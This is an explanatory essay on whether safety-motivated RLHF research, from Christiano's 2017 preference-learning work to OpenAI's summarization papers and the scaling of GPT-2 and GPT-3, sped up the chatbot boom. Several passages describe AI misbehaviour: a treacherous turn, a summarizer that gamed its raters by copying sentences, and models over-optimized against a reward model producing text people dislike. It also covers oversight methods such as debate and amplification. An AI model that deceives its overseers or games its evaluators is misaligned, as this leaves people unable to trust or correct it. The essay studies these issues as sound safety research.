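# Whether RLHF research done for AI safety accelerated the chatbot boom

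## What is RLHF, and what would it mean for research on it to speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Researchers who mainly wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI did much of the work of applying it to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release on 30 November 2022 set off the chatbot boom, a surge of use, investment and competition.

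People involved in this history disagree about how much the research contributed to the boom. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers (those who study how to make AI systems do what people intend) played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and he counts their work on RLHF as part of that role. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, includes himself in the criticism. Paul Christiano, one of the method's main developers, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it simply to imitate good dialogues. Ngo quotes that claim and finds the arguments for it "very suspect". Part of the disagreement is over the technical question of what RLHF adds to a language model that simpler training does not.

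### From a base model to an assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict text. The model processes a very large amount of writing, mostly from the web, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. To generate text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

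This training does not specifically teach a model to answer questions. On the web, a question often appears in a list of other questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. It also shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, replied in two sentences that Bush was president and when he served.

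Both models had learned the fact, but the later training changed what the model did with it. Some of what looks like new ability in a chatbot may therefore be ability the base model already had, made usable. In the strong version of this idea, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory, the base model determines most of the potential and later training draws it out. He reports that the Allen Institute raised one small model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its original training unchanged. He now thinks the theory applies only when the later training is light, because developers of leading models have begun to use far more computing power on the later stages.

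The simplest way to turn a model that continues text into one that answers prompts is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue the same next-token training on those examples. They normally score only the answers, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. They also mark each message as the user's or the assistant's, so that the model can tell where its reply begins. When the examples are tasks stated in plain language, this is called instruction tuning. In the standard recipe around the time of ChatGPT's release, about ten thousand examples were enough for this step.

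One drawback of SFT is that someone must write the good answers. Another is that it trains the model to imitate those answers one token at a time, which gives it no information about whether a different answer would have been terrible or nearly as good.

### Training on comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and a designer has to write the rule that assigns the reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, and notes that programs often find loopholes in the rules designers do manage to write. A rule that rewards helpful answers is at least as hard to write. RLHF avoids the need to write one by learning the reward from people.

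The usual starting point is a model that has already gone through SFT. Developers have it write two answers to the same prompt, a person marks the better one, and the process repeats over tens of thousands of prompts. The developers then train a reward model, a model that predicts which output people would prefer. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an altered last layer, so that it returns a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns scores into predictions:

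P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x. P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) is the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose somebody asks for help with a tax form, and the reward model gives a clear answer a score of 2 and a muddled answer a score of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 people would pick the clear answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice a person made. This is 0.31 if the person picked the clear answer and 1.31 if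 they picked the muddled one, and picking the muddled answer shifts the scores more because the model considered it less likely.

Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

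In this expression, π is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average score over the prompts and the answers π writes to them. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. For a given prompt, it is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers π writes, and training uses its average over the prompts. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how heavily drift is penalized.

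Researchers penalize the language model for drifting too far from its starting version, before RLHF, because the reward model only approximates what people like. If they train the language model hard enough on the reward model's score alone, it ends up producing whatever text the reward model overrates.

The tax question shows the trade-off. Suppose the clear and muddled answers are the only two possible, the starting model gives each half the time, and β is 0.5. A model that doesn't change scores 1.5 on average and has no penalty, so its total is 1.5. A model that always gives the clear answer scores 2 but loses 0.5 × 0.69 for its drift, so its total is 1.65. The best total, about 1.72, comes from giving the clear answer 88% of the time. That share would be closer to 50% with a higher β and closer to 100% with a lower one.

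RLHF is thus based on judgments of whole answers, and it teaches a model what to avoid as well as what to produce. Lambert thinks this makes it carry over to new kinds of request far better than instruction tuning does. Yet he also describes training on preferences as largely changing style, with a smaller gain in capability. Style could still matter a great deal commercially, because a pleasant and reliable assistant may attract many more users than an equally knowledgeable one without those qualities.

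The safety case and the commercial case for RLHF also depend on the same training step. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes safer outputs more likely, and if they reward helpfulness in a model that has only been trained to predict text, the model also becomes more usable. Both effects depend on raters recognising good answers and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully. A company that wanted only a better product and a researcher who wanted only a safer system could have used much the same procedure, with different instructions to the raters.

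### Four links between the research and faster AI

The claim that RLHF research accelerated AI by way of ChatGPT is a chain of four claims, each of which can fail.

1. *The research changed what could be built.* This fails if developers in 2022 could have made an equally good assistant by other means, such as SFT on well-chosen dialogues.
2. *The change improved ChatGPT.* A real technical advance might still have contributed little to this product, if most of its quality came from a stronger base model.
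3. *ChatGPT's quality caused the boom.* Perhaps a free and simple chat page did more to attract the public than the quality of the replies did.
4. *The boom sped up AI.* The money might have arrived within a few months anyway, or have gone mostly into applications and marketing.

Anyone who gives each of the four links an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance. This calculation treats each link as either true or false, but the links are matters of degree. RLHF may have produced some of ChatGPT's quality, and that quality may have caused some of the boom. If the fractions were small at several links, the overall effect would be small even if every link held.

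Writers often skip the steps between RLHF and the public's response to ChatGPT. Lambert, for example, states that RLHF "enabled the massive success" of ChatGPT's release. His strongest evidence is OpenAI's announcement that it trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using nearly the same methods as for an earlier model, InstructGPT. This establishes that OpenAI used RLHF, but not what ChatGPT would have been like without it or how the public would have received that version.

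RLHF research could also have sped up AI by contributing to later training methods, even if it had no effect on ChatGPT's popularity. Lambert expects people to see RLHF as the bridge to newer kinds of reinforcement learning on language models, in which the reward comes from checking an answer in mathematics or code instead of from human preference. Those methods build on the infrastructure and ideas of RLHF.

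### Earlier than what?

In this dispute, acceleration means how much earlier a given level of AI capability arrives than it would have without the work in question. Billions of dollars of new investment are evidence of acceleration only to the extent that they make capabilities arrive sooner. Whether an acceleration is harmful is a separate question, and Ngo does not claim to be confident that this one was.

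The hard part is estimating the research's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a firm opens a bridge in 2020, and a second firm, with its permits ready, would have opened an equally good bridge at the same spot in 2021. Every crossing since 2020 has used the first firm's bridge, but the counterfactual effect of that firm's work is one year of crossings. The work was highly replaceable, meaning that somebody else would soon have done it or produced an equally good substitute. If the alternative had been a slow ferry, the work would have been less replaceable, and its effect would have been larger and lasted longer.

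A one-year lead in AI progress could grow or shrink over time. Ngo reasons that progress takes time, so doing things earlier lets people do more later. Christiano, in a passage that Ngo quotes, expects the opposite for investment in language models, because early spending uses up the easy gains and slows later progress. The definition of acceleration doesn't settle which view is closer to the truth, but the size of any acceleration depends heavily on the answer.

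The estimated effect also depends on whether one imagines removing a single team or all safety-motivated researchers. Ngo observes that the people most likely to have launched something like ChatGPT, had OpenAI held back, were themselves researchers nominally motivated by safety, and that they defended their own work by saying somebody else would do it. One researcher or team could therefore have had little counterfactual effect, because another would have done the same work, even if safety-motivated researchers as a group had a large one.

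### The method, the people and the product

Discussions of this subject often confuse RLHF as a method, the people who worked on it, and ChatGPT as a product. The basic idea of the method is older than the safety researchers' work on it. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to two 2011 papers that independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours. Programs that learned from people's direct ratings are older still. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which later authors often cite as the founding work on RLHF, used the earlier name, preference-based reinforcement learning. Without the safety researchers, the basic idea would still have existed, though perhaps not a working version for language models by 2022.

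The people who worked on RLHF also did much else. Ngo's case against them relies heavily on their role in building larger language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that part of the case would hold even if RLHF made little difference to ChatGPT. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and describes a hypothetical history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. Removing the leading companies' safety focus, along with any push they gave to progress, is a much larger change than removing one training method, so an answer about one cannot serve as an answer about the other.

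ChatGPT combined a base model, several stages of fine-tuning and a web page where anyone could type a question, so its success alone doesn't show how much RLHF contributed. Judging that would require comparing versions with the same base model and web page that differ only in their fine-tuning. Crediting the safety researchers would also require estimating what other developers would have done by then without their work.

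## Why did safety researchers develop RLHF between 2015 and 2020?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF because nobody could build or test the more ambitious safety methods he had in mind without it. He did not expect RLHF alone to make very capable AI systems safe. Between 2015 and 2020, he and his colleagues went from describing the idea in blog posts to using it to train simulated robots, then a small language model, and finally models whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones.

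### The case for learning from human judgements

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take actions they would rate highly. The alternatives included trying to write human values down as a formula or to define mathematically what counts as having little impact on the world.

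Christiano saw two serious problems with his own approach. People often can't tell whether an action will have good consequences. A system might also behave well while people are checking it and then cause harm too quickly for anyone to respond, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. He was unsure whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, but he thought many of the possible remedies would still involve learning from expensive human judgements.

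According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought human judgements cost too much for anyone to train a modern AI system on them, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if somebody did. Christiano wanted to remove that objection so that people would start working on the deeper problems.

His early blog posts, which the website Arbital also carries, are mostly about cost. Arbital's copy of *Efficient feedback* uses the example of a system that answers questions. Developers could train it to imitate answers that people wrote, but Christiano had three objections:

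- Imitation treats every answer that differs from the human one as equally wrong.
- It pushes the system to answer as a person would, even when it would do better to answer in a stilted but clear way, or to admit that it doesn't know something any person would know.
- In a long conversation, users react to the system's mistakes with questions unlike any in the training examples.

Having people rate the system's own answers would deal with all three, but each new version of the system would need new ratings. Christiano therefore suggested training a second system to predict the ratings and using its predictions to train the first. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, also on Arbital, he added that raters should compare two answers instead of scoring one, because they often can't judge how good an answer is on an absolute scale. Together, the two posts describe a reward model trained on comparisons,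 and their main example is close to a chatbot.

The more ambitious methods need the same components as RLHF. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of an AI model, developers train a new model to match what they achieved together, and the process repeats. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Both methods are meant to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided, and both require a model to learn from a slow and expensive judge. RLHF is the simplest form of this learning. It also provides the baseline researchers need to show that debate improves on ordinary human feedback. Amplification and debate have remained research methods much longer than RLHF did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such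 a protocol in production.

Christiano's argument depends on whether people, with enough help from other AI systems, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If they can't, RLHF is a first step towards a method that will never work. Christiano accepts that this would be a powerful argument against the research, because most of the benefits he claims would not be real. But he thinks nobody has shown that the approach must fail.

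*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems, including "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising an AI system when people can't check everything it does. In its example, an office-cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers but put aside a stray phone. The robot could learn the difference by asking people whether they had lost anything, but it couldn't ask about every object. Christiano wrote the paper with five others, including three researchers at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. They presented safety as preventing accidents in practical machine learning, without relying on scenarios about superintelligence, and they expected this work to make AI systems more useful.

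### Robots and video games

Christiano joined OpenAI after completing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). His first idea for an experiment was to have a program stand in for the human rater, giving only as much feedback as a person could. Dario Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people would make a more convincing demonstration.

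*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) reported the results. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at its competitor DeepMind. The other author was Tom Brown.

Researchers trained agents, programs that act in a simulated world, from scratch without showing them the score for the task. A contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, the contractor chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. A reward model trained on these judgements predicted a reward for every moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other. The researchers also assumed a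 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The agent kept practising to earn more predicted reward, which produced new clips to compare.

The first tests used eight tasks with simulated robots. Each task had a true score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to check its progress. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true score. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always picked the higher-scoring clip, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true score, perhaps because the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually leads to a high score later.

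Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each game, were more mixed. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even an agent trained on perfectly consistent comparisons from a program did worse than one trained on the true score. In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the true score with a standard method. An agent that tries moves at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely scores, whereas the raters rewarded it for getting closer. The size of these gaps is uncertain, because each result with human raters comes from a single training run.

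Most of these tasks already had a score, so they could show only that human feedback was a workable substitute. The more striking demonstrations used tasks with no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip or demonstrate one. Another robot learned to run on one leg, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave the feedback for these three tasks themselves, so the results don't show how well feedback from contractors would have worked.

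In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. If each clip lasts a second and a half, 5,500 comparisons, with two clips per comparison, cover about four and a half hours of play, while an Atari agent may need thousands of hours to become good. The team estimated that training on one game cost about $25 for computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 for labour. This was their answer to the objection that human feedback would be too expensive. They said their main contribution was to show that an approach others had used on simpler tasks also worked with modern deep learning.

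They also found that the timing of the feedback mattered. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, repeating the same rally indefinitely. They had trained the reward model only on comparisons of the agent's clumsy early play, so it captured only part of the goal. Later teams had to decide how often to collect new feedback from their raters.

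"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) presents its method in the abstract as a way for AI systems to "interact usefully with real-world environments" and as a way to make human oversight practical. The introduction describes hard-to-specify goals as a limit on the impact of reinforcement learning and connects them to the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives people don't share.

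### The first attempts with language

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by the three DeepMind authors and three other researchers, developed the safety side of the idea. It proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback as a general way to make agents behave as the user intends. It also extended the idea to recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained this way help people evaluate the next, more capable system.

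At OpenAI, Christiano wanted to move to language, which he considered the most important setting for studying alignment. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, who went on to lead the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, helped him build a prototype. It used an LSTM, a kind of neural network common in language models before the transformer, the design behind GPT. The results did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later judged both schedules too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

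Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in the same period. He planned to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that the research should focus on language. In 2018 he started a larger team, which built much of its infrastructure while colleagues developed the language model GPT-2.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, published the team's first results, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They asked raters to choose the best of four pieces of text, so that a rater had to read the prompt only once for several comparisons. The reward model's predicted probability that a rater would choose text number b was

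P(b) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) + exp(r(x, y₃)) + exp(r(x, y₄))]

This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to four. The team trained the language model on the reward model's scores using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and others at OpenAI had published in 2017.

The team also added the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, an idea from earlier work on music and dialogue by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. For any reward r and penalty strength β, the ideal trade-off is

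π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. In the earlier tax example, the odds of the clear answer rise by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. Without the penalty, a model that the team rewarded for cheerful text filled its output with high-scoring nonsense such as "easily easily easily".

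The method worked well for style. The model had to continue excerpts from fiction in either a happy or a vividly descriptive way. After training on about 5,000 human choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for description. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear further improvement. Raters also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on an automatic measure of sentiment in 77% of cases.

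For the harder task of summarizing, the team collected 60,000 human choices on posts from the website Reddit and another 60,000 on news articles. The model wrote about two million summaries while learning each task, so people judged only a small part of its output. Raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by humans 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But the team found that the model was mostly copying, taking whole sentences from the original text 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Raters even slightly preferred a program that always copied the first three sentences.

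Copying did make the summaries more accurate. Of the 30 summaries they checked from each source, the researchers found 26 accurate ones for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only with SFT. But they had wanted a model that could summarize a text in its own words. They had told the raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying, and copied sentences are easy for a hurried rater to check. The result was a small case of the problem Christiano had worried about from the beginning, in which a system learns what its evaluators reward instead of what they care about.

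One night, a programming error produced a more alarming example. It reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what raters liked least. Reversing the reward alone should have led to gibberish, but the error also reversed the drift penalty, and the two changes together kept the text fluent. The team had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

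The researchers blamed the copying mainly on poor data. Raters had worked while the model was training and received new text continuously, which made it hard to catch careless work in time. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the raters only about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They planned to collect judgements in batches in future.

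### Summaries that people preferred

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger, GPT-3-style models, and many of their changes concerned the raters. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Raters now agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons in a test set, about as often as researchers agreed with one another, although choosing between two summaries is easier than choosing among four. The team also started reinforcement learning from a model that had gone through SFT, which Ziegler and colleagues had tried only as a variant. With that change, the method had the three stages that OpenAI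 later used for its assistants: SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

The team gathered 64,832 comparisons and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time after RLHF, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large after SFT alone. A 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still after RLHF, and raters gave 45% of its summaries the top mark for overall quality, compared with 20% for its SFT version.

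Part of this advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, which can hold more information. Length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. After the team corrected for length, people still preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time. Without training on news, the model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had been trained on news summaries.

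These results are strong evidence that RLHF can beat imitation of ordinary human writing, but not that it can beat imitation of excellent writing. The SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly for their own posts, while RLHF used thousands of hours of careful work by trained raters. A fairer test would have been to pay the same people to spend the same time writing good summaries, then train an SFT model on those. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had not run this comparison because of the expense. They expected RLHF to have a greater advantage on tasks where good examples are very slow or difficult to write. The missing comparison is directly relevant to Christiano's claim that imitation would have worked about as well for ChatGPT.

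The team also tested how far they could trust the reward model by training a series of models with weaker and weaker drift penalties and asking people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. At the extreme, people tended to dislike the summaries it rated highest. RLHF could therefore improve a model considerably, but only if developers limited how far they optimized it against the reward model.

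By then the method had become expensive to run. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 specialized AI chips for a day. A company with a product to improve could afford that, and Christiano later described the results as seemingly ready for production. Some members of the team began applying them to OpenAI's products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work, and Leike, who had by then moved from DeepMind, took over.

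### How far safety was the motive

"Safety-motivated" describes Christiano well. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he explains the value of alignment work by asking what could make the world irreversibly worse and naming human extinction. His early posts are better evidence of why he began, because he wrote them before RLHF had any commercial value and before anyone had criticized him for it. In them, he argued for making feedback cheaper because that would make the more interactive approaches to controlling AI practical, and because the expense was already holding up experiments on the control problem. Irving's plan to move on to debate and the DeepMind group's 2018 proposal also suggest that safety was the main purpose.

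The motives of some co-authors are less clear. Radford was the lead author of the papers that introduced GPT and GPT-2, and Brown of the one that introduced GPT-3. Amodei worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well as on *Concrete Problems*. All three may still have been concerned about safety, but since they also helped build more powerful models, their co-authorship of an RLHF paper is weak evidence of why they worked on it.

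The safety researchers also openly acknowledged that the method had uses beyond safety. In Arbital's copy of *Reward engineering*, Christiano wrote that this kind of research was broadly useful in AI and especially important for controlling it. Ziegler and colleagues called their work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On capability, they singled out dialogue as a task whose goal is hard to define without a human taking part. On safety, they wrote that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all require people and AI systems to communicate, and that people use language to communicate complex ideas.

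Stiennon and colleagues put more weight on safety, but they used the term alignment broadly. They wrote that their main motivation was the benefit of aligning algorithms with their designers' preferences. This covered both future systems whose mistakes would be subtle and dangerous and present-day products such as video recommendations that promote clickbait. They warned that the same techniques could help someone train a more manipulative model, and that more capable systems could put many people out of work.

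These statements have biases. Researchers writing for a machine learning audience had reason to stress usefulness, and in his later accounts Christiano was partly answering critics who blame him for speeding up AI. Still, the papers and posts from before the boom agree that the people who led the work wanted to reduce risks from advanced AI, and knew they were doing so by making AI systems better at what people asked of them.

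In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano called RLHF a natural step that he had expected somebody to take at some point, so his own contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He meant accelerating RLHF, which would give researchers more time to find its flaws and build on it. The benefit he hoped for and the harm his critics allege therefore both depend on how much earlier the method arrived because of this work.

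## Were the GPT models scaled up so that RLHF could be applied to them?

The chance to apply RLHF was one of several reasons for scaling up the GPT models. Researchers on OpenAI's safety team built GPT-2 partly because they wanted language models capable enough to learn from human feedback. This was much less of a reason for GPT-3, which was far larger than their RLHF experiments needed and which OpenAI had other reasons to build. But many of the people who scaled up these models were motivated by safety. Safety researchers may therefore have sped up AI mainly by building larger base models, even if RLHF itself made little difference.

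### The remark in *Building Anthropic*

The claim that OpenAI scaled up its models for RLHF comes from *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to start in 2021. One founder recalls their hope that language models would have to absorb people's unstated knowledge, at a time when many feared that powerful AI would not understand human values. Another says RLHF "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. A third adds that the scaling work happened within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would help persuade people to take safety seriously.

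Amodei almost certainly made the remark about RLHF. In a transcript of the Anthropic conversation that separates the voices, the remark is attributed to the same speaker who replies "never explicitly" when somebody suggests that Dario had pitched AI to a colleague. That speaker also says he was writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while at Google. A listener who drew attention to the remark online also thought the voice was Amodei's, and that the comment about forecasting came from Chris Olah. The identification of Olah is less certain, because two people sometimes have the same label in the transcript.

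RLHF and forecasting are different reasons to build large models. RLHF needs a model that can write answers worth comparing, because a model learns little about what people value from a person's choice between two incoherent answers. Forecasting needs models of many sizes, so that researchers can measure how performance changes with size. Amodei's group found that errors in predicting the next token fell smoothly as models grew, a pattern they called scaling laws, although particular skills could appear abruptly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he gives the example of adding two three-digit numbers, which a model with 5 billion parameters always gets wrong and one with 100 billion gets right 70% or 80% of the time. Teams that want to warn people about future models need this information, and so do companies deciding how much to spend on them.

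### How the safety team came to build GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei had given a similar reason much earlier. *Empire of AI* (2025), journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, quotes him as telling her in 2019 that his team wanted a model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with". He wanted it to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences. According to Hao, his team had begun with the backflipping robot and wanted to move beyond toy tasks. Radford's first GPT model looked like a good way to do that, but it was too limited. Radford then worked with Amodei, collecting a larger and more varied set of text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of larger models, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

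GPT-3 was a much bigger step, with 175 billion parameters. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of the most powerful chips then available for training AI, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single language model. Until then, researchers had considered a model large if its training took a few dozen chips. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some argued that scaling up gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and OpenAI's other leaders backed him.

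In Hao's account, Amodei recognized that larger models could worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2. He concluded that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the resulting model immediately, because a lead over other developers would give it time to make the model safe. This argument would apply even if nobody had invented RLHF, since it depends only on the belief that someone less careful would otherwise build such a model first.

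It also depends on OpenAI keeping its lead to itself, but the company published papers describing its methods, and in June 2020 it announced a service that let outside developers use GPT-3 in their own software. Amodei apparently had not intended such a quick commercial release and felt that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had misled him.

### Other reasons for scaling

Amodei began to believe in scaling before he worked on RLHF. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he said he had formed the view gradually between 2014 and 2017, starting with a job in speech recognition at Baidu's American lab. He tried making the networks bigger, training them for longer and giving them more data, and saw very consistent patterns. Shortly before OpenAI started, he met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the patterns he had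 seen in speech recognition were general, and he later saw them in video games and robotics too. GPT-1 convinced him about language because developers could adapt it to many tasks with a little extra training. He did not mention RLHF in this part of the interview.

Amodei again didn't give RLHF as the reason for GPT-3 when the investor Anjney Midha asked him about the move from GPT-2. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he recalls that GPT-2 could learn to translate English into French from five examples in its prompt. The translations were terrible, but his group saw no reason why the model wouldn't keep improving as they scaled it up. Later in the same conversation he calls himself one of the inventors of RLHF, so he had the method in mind.

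Radford's work had separate origins too. One commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) argues that training a transformer to predict text was a natural thing to try, and that Radford introduced it at OpenAI "with no relationship to alignment".

OpenAI's other leaders had their own reasons to want a huge model. Hao writes that Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, that Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and that Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. Microsoft was also considering investing $1 billion in OpenAI, and Bill Gates was the one holdout. OpenAI's game-playing and robotics projects had not impressed him, and he wanted a model that could understand books and answer questions about them, as a research assistant would. In April 2019, a small group of OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged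 GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial reason to improve its language models before it built GPT-3.

### How far to trust "the whole reason"

Amodei's 2019 statement is better evidence than his later one because he made it while the work was under way, before Anthropic existed and before anyone blamed safety researchers for ChatGPT. He made the later remark, in *Building Anthropic*, at least four years after GPT-2's release, in a recording his company made about itself. Anthropic justifies building powerful models partly by arguing that safety research needs them, so he had an interest in remembering safety and scaling as a single project. He was also speaking casually, picking up a colleague's unfinished sentence. Still, the two statements agree, and the listener who publicized the later one had already heard the same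 thing from an OpenAI employee. RLHF was probably a sincere reason for scaling up the models, not one Amodei made up afterwards.

Wanting to test RLHF on language does not fully explain the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The team did need a better model than the small one in Christiano's 2017 prototype, but its successful experiments with style and summaries used models of between 774 million and 6.7 billion parameters, the largest of which was less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size.

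The methods meant to go beyond RLHF give a better safety reason for building GPT-3. Amodei told Patel that the quality of the models had held back attempts at debate, because a person can't judge an argument between two systems unless both are coherent. He described safety and scaling as two snakes coiled around each other. Christiano's experience partly supports him. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that he had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. The methods did need much larger models, but Christiano's expectations at the time would not have required the full GPT-3.

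By March 2022, Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, were giving a broader justification. They told the Future of Life Institute that they thought of large models as infrastructure for safety research, like a computing cluster, and that models of different sizes have different safety problems. For example, a small model may ramble in response to a question it can't answer, while a larger one may keep producing arguments for a plausible but false answer. Dario Amodei added that Anthropic should work with models reasonably close to the state of the art but should not race ahead of other developers. This was more cautious than his position on GPT-3, as Hao describes it.

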